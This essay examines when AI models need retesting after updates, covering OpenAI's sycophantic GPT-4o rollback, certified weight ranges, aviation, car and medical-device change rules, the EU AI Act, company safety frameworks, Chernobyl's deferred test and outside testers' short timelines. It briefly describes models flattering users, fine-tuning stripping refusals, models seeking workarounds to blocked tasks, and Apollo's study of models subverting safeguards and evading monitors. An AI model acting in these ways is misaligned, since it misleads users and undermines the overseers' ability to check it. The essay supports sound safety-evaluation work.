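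The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

Afterwards OpenAI made several commitments. It would:

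- treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even if the figures looked good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its checks before release;
- improve its automated tests and user trials, and give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release;
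- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

Repeating every existing test would not have helped OpenAI, because none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI had already tested the final combination of changes, which is what supporters of full retesting recommend. They can point out that the separate changes looked harmless and only the combination caused trouble. Ten changes can form 45 pairs and more than 1,000 combinations, so they can argue that no developer can analyse them all and that testing the final combination is the sensible course.

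The small user trial was not an independent check either, because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as did the new training reward. If users rate flattery highly, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on both. Such a trial can show that an update is popular, but it needs a different measure to show whether the update is good for people.

### A certified range for the weights

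Developers could avoid testing each update by allowing only updates that cannot break a stated property. To do this, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues choose a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an old task, and look for a range around each weight so that the model always meets the requirement as long as every weight stays within its range. If an update pushes a weight outside its range, they move it back to the nearest limit.

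Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight. If the weight is 2 and the input is 3, the output is 6. Letting the weight vary from 1.9 to 2.1 keeps the output for that input between 5.7 and 6.3. If the output is required to be above 5, every weight in that range meets the requirement, so nobody needs to test them one by one. If an update proposes a weight of 2.4, the method changes it to 2.1.

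In a neural network, the method carries such upper and lower limits through each layer and calculates the worst possible result on a set of examples. An optimisation procedure searches for wider weight ranges that keep this result acceptable, and a final calculation certifies them. As long as the weights stay within those ranges, the guarantee holds for any training data and any training method, even over a long series of updates.

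Because the examples are only a sample, the guarantee needs a safety margin. For a failure rate, the margin is

√(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 1,000 examples and a β of 5 per cent, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To certify a failure rate below 0.3 per cent, a developer would need at least 166,000 examples, even if the worst-case calculation showed no failures on any of them. The rule of three needs only 1,000 tests for a single fixed model, since this more general formula is inefficient for rare failures.

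The researchers tried the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits and on ResNet18, an image classifier, where later updates changed only the last layer. They also trained one-layer classifiers for hate speech and for the sentiment of reviews, using numerical representations of text from large companies' models, which stayed frozen. The classifiers kept a guaranteed level of accuracy on the old task and often learned the new one about as well as with ordinary methods, though some were slightly less accurate on it.

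None of these experiments certified that a chatbot would keep refusing dangerous requests. The calculated limits become looser in deeper and wider networks, so the permitted ranges for the early layers may shrink until those layers can hardly change. The guarantee also concerns average performance on inputs like the old examples, and an attacker will avoid such inputs. It covers only the weights, so a new tool or system prompt could still make the product unsafe. For now, the method suits a small classifier, such as a filter that needs frequent updates, better than the model the filter protects.

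### Reasons good enough to rely on old results

For most AI updates, developers need both argument and testing. They need a complete record of what changed and a reason why the property in question doesn't depend on those changes. They also need to show that the old tests covered the new conditions of use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes statistical work that lets an assessor use old evidence when there is reason to believe that a system is "no worse" in its new situation. For example, removing a model's access to email gives reason to believe that it is no more likely to leak information by email. It gives less support to claims about the model's behaviour in general, because some models look for workarounds when they can't finish a task.

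A new test should try to prove the argument wrong. If a developer says that a new memory feature does not affect refusals, testers should put misleading notes in the memory and then make dangerous requests. They would learn very little from repeating the old requests with an empty memory. Developers should also keep the previous version ready, as OpenAI did, so they can return to a system they have already tested.

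Developers can measure how reliable their judgements are. Before each update, the engineers would write down which test results they expect to stay the same. Testers would then repeat all the tests for a random sample of updates. If the engineers were right about 60 sampled updates in a row, the upper limit on their error rate would be about 5 per cent by the rule of three. That would support the 95 per cent confidence in the earlier example. Supporting 99 per cent confidence would require 300 correct updates in a row. These figures would apply only to similar kinds of update and to properties that the full set of tests can measure.

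## When rules require new tests after a change

A company that sells a system has a reason to call every change small, because a big change means more tests and a later launch. Regulators therefore set legal criteria for when a changed system can keep its old approval, rather than leaving the decision entirely to the company.

### Aircraft and cars

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. It requires a new one if a change is so extensive that the whole design needs a substantially complete new investigation. Few changes go that far. For the rest, the FAA decides whether the change is "significant". A change is automatically significant if the aircraft doesn't keep the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. For a significant change, the maker must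 meet today's safety rules instead of those that applied to the original design. Exceptions cover parts that the change doesn't affect and cases where compliance would be impractical or add little to safety.

The FAA considers each change together with earlier relevant ones, which makes it harder to pass off a major redesign as a series of small changes. But the rule works only if the regulator knows about the changes. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate from 1967. During development, Boeing had raised the limit on how far a new flight-control program could move the tail stabiliser at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA staff assessing the aircraft did not know this. The program contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

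Car makers can change the software in a million vehicles overnight, so UN Regulation No. 156, which has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, covers the update process as well as the updates. An authority first audits how the manufacturer manages updates and issues a certificate that lasts three years. The manufacturer must record whether each update affects any approved system, such as the brakes, or adds or changes functions compared with the approved vehicle. If an update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it. An identification number shows which approved software a car should have.

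Under this system, manufacturers don't submit most updates to the authority, which keeps security fixes quick. However, the manufacturer decides which updates affect the approval, and the authority may not discover a wrong decision until a later audit.

### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device ordinarily needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. This is inconvenient for makers who want to retrain their AI software regularly. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

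Suppose a company sells software that alerts radiologists to possible bleeding in brain scans, and that the FDA has approved it for two brands of scanner, A and B. A simplified plan would have three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The company will retrain the software on new scans and extend it to brand C. The intended use stays the same.
- **Modification protocol.** The company will test each new version on 300 scans with bleeding, 100 from each brand, that it has not used in training. The software must find at least 270 of the 300 bleeds, and at least 88 of the 100 for each brand. It may raise no more than 30 false alarms on 300 scans without bleeding.
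- **Impact assessment.** Retraining could improve results for brand C at the expense of A or B, which is why the protocol sets a minimum for each brand.

The retrained software finds 98 bleeds for brand A, 97 for B and 84 for C. The total of 279 passes, but the result for C fails, so the company can't release this version under the plan. If the software had found 90 for C and kept false alarms within the limit, the company could have released it without asking the FDA again. A version that also looks for tumours would need a new submission however well it performed, because detecting tumours is a new use.

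The plan should also limit repeat attempts. Software that really finds 84 per cent of bleeds for brand C would still find at least 88 out of 100 by luck about one time in six. With three attempts on fresh scans, its chance of passing at least once would be over 40 per cent.

A change control plan works well for changes whose effects the maker can describe and measure beforehand. It would have been less useful for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the company had no test for sycophancy and so could not have set a pass mark.

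### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before release, and again after a "substantial modification". A change after release is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a learning system that the provider described in the first assessment don't count as substantial, much as with the FDA's plans. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

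These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, the rule on substantial modification does not yet apply in December 2026.

By contrast, the duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

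The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model usually becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 10²⁵. If the company can't find out how much computing power the original used, it uses a third of the relevant threshold in the guidelines instead.

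This criterion is easy to apply and spares thousands of small companies the duties of a large developer, but it is a poor guide to whether a model is still safe. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning Llama-2 on ten harmful examples removed many of its refusals and used less than a millionth of the computing power of its original training.

### The Code of Practice and "similarly safe" models

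Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can show they comply with the Act by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The Code calls for a full risk assessment before release and lighter evaluations at trigger points the company chooses, such as those based on time, computing power, stage of development or new tools.

After release, the company must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how OpenAI meets these requirements, says it will not consider a regular update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if OpenAI plans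 to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

To qualify for the last exception, a model must compare well with a reference model whose risks the company already understands and has good reason to consider acceptable. The new model must not create materially different ways for serious harm to happen, and its scores on light tests of dangerous capability must be at most negligibly higher. The company must also know of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards likely to raise the risk.

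Light tests can save a company from repeating months of work on a nearly identical model, but the approach works only if the tests can tell the two models apart. That is harder once models reach the top of a test's scale, as Claude Mythos Preview did on many tests. Two models can also look equally safe but respond differently to later fine-tuning, as Llama-2 and Gemma did.

### How Anthropic moved from set intervals to risk reports

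Companies also set rules in their own policies for when to test again. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, so a fourfold increase means that a model has improved as much as it would have with four times the computing power and the old algorithms.

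By version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the time limit was six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the effect of these improvements. A model that reached either limit needed a comprehensive assessment, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month. Below both limits, "no further testing is necessary", although the official in charge of the policy could still order an assessment.

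Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had undergone a full assessment, so small increases accumulated. A model with three times the effective compute of the last assessed model would not have needed a new assessment. If the next model had 1.5 times the effective compute of that one, it would have 4.5 times that of the last assessed model, and Anthropic would have had to assess it.

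Version 3.0 replaced this scheme in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, differs from version 2.2 in these ways:

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic must produce | A full assessment of one model's dangerous capabilities | A risk report on all its public models and the riskiest internal ones |
| Regular interval | Six months of accumulated improvements | Three to six months |
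| Size of change that requires extra work | Fourfold effective compute | A public model "significantly more capable", or an internal one significantly riskier, than those it has already analysed publicly |
| Deadline for the extra work | Ideally about a month | At release for a public model, within 30 days of the finding for an internal one |

The risk reports cover more than the old assessments did, including safeguards, the models' behaviour, the overall level of risk and any noteworthy departures from the practices in the previous report. They come at least twice a year, even if no model has changed much. But the policy no longer specifies how large an improvement requires new tests. Anthropic still publishes a system card with new models, but the risk reports aren't tied to individual releases.

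Anthropic's main argument for the wider rewrite was that if a careful company paused alone, less careful competitors would take the lead. On testing, it says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, mention the company's further argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because that would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause.

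Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the change but came to see the reports as valuable, especially for models that only staff can use. They still object that Anthropic largely reports on itself, since the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. The loss of the fourfold limit matters less to outsiders than it may seem, because they could not have checked Anthropic's figures for effective compute either. It matters more inside the company, because staff can dispute the meaning of "significantly" more easily than they can dispute a number.

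A regular report could also miss a sudden change in a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The extra analyses are meant to cover such changes, but Anthropic starts them only after it has recognised one.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

OpenAI relies mainly on judgement. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a danger threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release publicly. It also includes significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes mean the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

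A footnote adds that when OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model below the "High" danger threshold, the resulting versions will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly. This makes sense for weapons, because losing its refusals doesn't make a model more capable. It makes less sense for harms that require little skill, such as encouraging a user's delusions, but the framework doesn't cover those.

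In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI now also requires its safety reviews between the stages of a model's life.

In its first policy, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.0, from September 2025, has no such figures, so Google DeepMind gave up fixed numbers before Anthropic did. The company instead promises a risk assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model, and another for later versions of the model that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

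### The scores for evaluation frequency

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) compared 12 companies' policies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One of its 65 criteria was how clearly a company commits to a schedule for testing its models.

Anthropic scored 100 per cent on this criterion, as the only company to specify both a time interval and an increase in computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90 per cent for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published the same month, found that nine of the same 12 policies address evaluation frequency. These results are compatible because METR recorded whether a policy covers the subject,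 while Stelling and colleagues looked for a definite schedule.

The study rated written promises and did not check whether companies kept them, so a company that tests every release without promising to could score badly. Anthropic also received its full marks for the scheme it dropped two months later. Version 3.4 still sets a time interval, now for reports, but it would presumably lose marks because it gives no figure for computing power.

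Written promises can have legal force, though. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate that framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A missed six-month deadline would be much easier to prove than a wrong judgement about whether a model was "significantly more capable", so companies may become more reluctant to promise definite dates.

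### A change that every trigger would miss

Most of these rules use one or more of three triggers: the size of the change, the time since the last review, and worrying behaviour in use. A single small update could meet none of them.

Suppose a company reviews its chatbot every six months, most recently in mid-February. On 1 March, it fine-tunes the model on 100 harmless examples to improve its tone. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, that was enough to remove most of some models' refusals. Suppose the same happens here:

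- **Size of the change.** The fine-tuning uses a tiny amount of computing power and makes the model no more capable, so it is far below any limit.
- **Time elapsed.** The next review is in mid-August, five and a half months away.
- **Observed behaviour.** The chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day, and one in 100,000 includes a dangerous request. The first such request will come after about 100 days on average, and until then the company has nothing to notice.

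The chatbot may already have helped someone do harm by the time anyone sees a warning. Each trigger would still catch other problems. A size limit would catch a much more capable model before its release. Regular reviews limit how long a fault can stay hidden, if they test for it. Observing GPT-4o in use revealed its sycophancy within days.

To catch the 1 March update, the company would need to run a short test after every change to the weights, however small. A test of twenty harmful requests would take minutes and almost certainly reveal damage this large. The company could keep its slower tests for larger changes. This would resemble the UN regulation for cars, under which the manufacturer checks every update but takes only some to the authority. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states only that the company "may from time to time" run light evaluations when it releases an updated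 model.

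## Can a test at the end of the schedule still stop a release?

A rule can require a company to run a test, but the test protects people only if a bad result can still change what the company does. By the last weeks of a project, the company has usually announced a release date and spent most of the budget, and a repair may cost more than it would have earlier, so managers have strong reasons to explain away a bad result.

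The company's willingness to act can matter more than the quality of the test. Suppose that 10 per cent of planned releases have a serious fault, that the final test finds 80 per cent of these faults, and that the company holds back half of the releases in which it finds one. The share of planned releases that reach the public with a serious fault is then

0.10 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.06

A perfect test would reduce this share only from 6 to 5 per cent. If the company kept the old test but acted on nine findings out of ten, the share would fall to 2.8 per cent.

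### How a final test loses its force

Final tests lose the most time to delays because they come last. Suppose a project has 40 weeks of development, four weeks of testing and a fixed launch date. If development runs 5 per cent late, the testers lose two weeks, which is half their time. They may still finish, but nobody will have time to correct a fault and test again.

Managers can also waive a test or defer it until the system is in service. Buyers often accept a system with a list of unfinished items, which is sensible for a missing label but risky for a test of an emergency function. The system runs normally without that function, so people may not notice that the test is overdue. The buyer also can no longer insist on the test by refusing to accept the system, which was the simplest way to do so.

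### The test that Chernobyl's unit 4 missed

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of a safety feature. The feature was meant for an emergency in which a large cooling pipe broke and the station lost its outside power. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops, and the designers wanted this "rundown" to power the pumps that fed water to the reactor until the diesel generators started.

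A Soviet commission found that Chernobyl's unit 4 entered service in December 1983 without a test of the rundown, which should have been among the pre-operational tests. The commission's report is included in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also called INSAG-7, by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The plant's website, Chornobyl NPP, gives the same account and adds that other reactors of this type, the RBMK, also started without the test.

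It is less certain who signed for acceptance. According to a second-hand account by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the verdict in a 1987 trial over the accident states that the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, signed a document on 31 December 1983 declaring that all tests had succeeded. Without that signature, thousands of employees could have lost bonuses of up to three months' pay. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) also describes pressure to finish, reporting that the unit started before the end of the year, without some commissioning tests, to meet a deadline for energy production.

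Engineers had tried the rundown on unit 3 in 1982, but the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough. Unit 4 would therefore probably have failed the test in 1983, and its managers would have had to delay the start or openly waive the requirement.

The plant tried again with improved equipment in 1984 and 1985. Alexander Kukhar, who headed an electrical laboratory there, describes both attempts in Karpan's Russian account of the accident, *Ответы на возникшие вопросы*. In 1984 nobody switched on the recording instruments in time, and staff could not repeat the test because the reactor had already shut down. In 1985 the instruments lost power, so staff decided to try again before the next shutdown for repairs. A lost recording might have delayed the test by only a day or two before acceptance, but the delay was months because the power station was already operating.

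They planned the next attempt for the afternoon of 25 April 1986. At 14:00 the grid controller in Kiev asked for a postponement, and the reactor kept producing power until late that evening with its emergency cooling disconnected for the test. The IAEA's advisers doubt that this contributed to the accident but consider it a sign of a poor attitude to safety. After midnight, with a new shift on duty, the reactor's power unexpectedly fell to 30 megawatts. The operators raised it to only 200, although the test programme called for at least 700. They changed the programme on the spot and went ahead.

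The test began at 01:23:04. After 36 seconds an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the reactor exploded. Nobody knows for certain what started the surge in power, but the IAEA's advisers think the control rods probably played a decisive part. The rods had graphite sections that displaced water as they entered the reactor, which could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom. Engineers had discovered this effect at another plant in 1983. The chief designer then announced a correction but did not make it.

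Deferring the rundown test probably also made it more dangerous. In an RBMK with fresh fuel, extra steam in the core slightly slows the reaction, but as the fuel burns up, extra steam starts to speed the reaction instead. By April 1986 unit 4 had run for more than two years, and the test slowed four of its eight main pumps, which increased the steam. A test in 1983 would have avoided combining extra steam with burned-up fuel, though it might well have left the faulty rods undiscovered.

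Accounts differ on who was to blame for the way the plant handled the test. In July 1986 Boris Shcherbina presented a government commission's findings to the Soviet leadership. According to the CC CPSU Politburo's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), he said the test programme was negligent and the people who wrote it had failed to clear it with the designers and the regulator. A later commission, whose report the IAEA published, thought such tests ought to need outside approval but found that the rules of the time did not require it. Chernobyl Critical's *Prelude*, an unsigned blog post, blames the designers for the missing test, arguing that the rundown existed only on paper and that the plant had to build it before anyone could test it.

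Accounts agree more about the pressure to produce. Shcherbina told the leadership that "all attention was focused on the production of electrical power", and the IAEA's advisers concluded that the Soviet regulator was too weak to counter that pressure.

### How long outside testers have with AI models

AI companies run most of their safety tests themselves. Outside testers bring other skills and have less to lose from a late launch, but they can influence the launch only if they finish in time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the testing periods that companies and testers have disclosed, using an AI model for the research and checking some of the results by hand. The table gives most of those figures. The table's figure for Astra comes from NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

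| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| OpenAI GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
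| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Google Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" |

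The EU's Code of Practice states that at least 20 business days (four weeks) of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several testing organisations have adopted, states that this much time is often necessary for substantially new systems. None of the OpenAI or Anthropic tests in the table lasted that long.

The figures don't prove that testing periods are steadily shrinking, because the testers did different jobs and companies often disclose no figure. Testers can have more time if they start earlier. Those who tried to provoke bad behaviour from GPT-4o in 2024 appear to have had about two and a half months before its launch, because OpenAI gave them versions from different stages of training.

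The time between the results and the launch matters too. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release and gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before that model's release. In less than a week, a company can postpone a launch or tighten a filter, but it would struggle to retrain a model and test it again.

A short testing period can also leave a company with no result. The testing organisation Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without Apollo's assessment.

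In July 2026, some testers said they were getting days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he said. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

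### Releases that companies held back

Companies can fairly answer that outside tests supplement much longer testing by their own staff, and that they have delayed releases over safety. In August 2026, OpenAI's internal tests could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking skills, so the company slowed the release, expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

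Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that by 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the rating, the first "critical" one for any model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI decided to give only a handful of partners the model's most advanced hacking capabilities.

The tests therefore changed when and how OpenAI released Astra. They may never have had much chance of stopping the release, since the company said in August that it would eventually go ahead, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Even with the delay, not every outside tester had enough time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, narrowed its assessment and got only four of the five business days of access it had agreed on.

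OpenAI had earlier twice postponed a model whose weights it planned to publish, the second time about a week before the new date. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* attributes the second delay to further safety checks. Samaa TV quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn is stronger evidence that late tests can stop a release, because OpenAI abandoned that version.

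In both Astra cases, the warning came from OpenAI's own tests. These cases show that OpenAI will sometimes act on what its staff find, but not that it would act on findings from an outsider who had worked for four days. In 2025 it had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update even though some of its expert testers felt that something was off.

Anthropic said in August 2026 that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be right, since a company with good safeguards has less reason to delay, but outsiders need time to examine the safeguards before they can tell whether it is.

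### Assessors inside the companies

One remedy is to let outsiders work inside a company long before a launch. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give assessors from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of its own employees. NPR points out a possible conflict of interest, because Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give each of four organisations a separate task. thezvi quotes the terms:

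- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, and whether monitors would notice if they tried.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

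These assessors can look at training records and unreleased checkpoints, and don't have to do all their work in the last week before a launch. OpenAI says this access will help the assessors find failures it had not anticipated, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo and Transluce are limited in what they can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

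thezvi also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A planned second assessment by Transluce, in early 2027, may come closest, because OpenAI intends to show it how test results inform release decisions. Even then, the company will decide whether to release. NPR reports that no law requires outside evaluations, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants one because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

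### Earlier tests and fixed criteria

Some testers want outside testing to happen during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, shares METR's view that the danger can begin before release. Earlier testing also produces results before the company has promised a release date, though the finished system still needs its own test.

A company can also decide in advance which results will stop a release. OpenAI had defined "critical" hacking skills before it tested Astra, so its staff did not have to agree on what counted as dangerous with a launch approaching. OpenAI also acted when it could not rule the danger out, without waiting for proof. Release criteria should specify whether an inconclusive or unfinished test blocks a release. Counting an unfinished test as a failure gives managers a reason to protect the testers' time, whereas counting it as a pass makes a release easier whenever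 development runs late.

Fixed criteria work only for dangers that someone has foreseen, and a company can rewrite the criteria. The US Navy changed its target for running without failure after its command system kept failing. A company could make such changes harder by publishing its criteria before testing begins and requiring someone outside the product team to approve any exception.

### Records of tests and decisions

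Published cases can't show how often late tests change decisions. A cancelled release makes the news, while a waived test may leave no public trace. To measure this, companies would need to keep the same record for every planned release, including those that went ahead on time:

- when each test was due to start and finish, and when it did;
- which tests someone waived or deferred, who approved this, and the new date;
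- which results would stop the release, written down before testing began;
- when decision-makers received each bad result, and what they changed.

An outside body could then compare equally serious findings that arrived at different times. If companies acted on most findings that came four weeks before launch but few that came three days before, the schedule would probably be the reason. The body could also check what share of deferred tests took place by their new dates. Chernobyl's rundown test would have appeared in such a record as overdue from the day unit 4 entered service.
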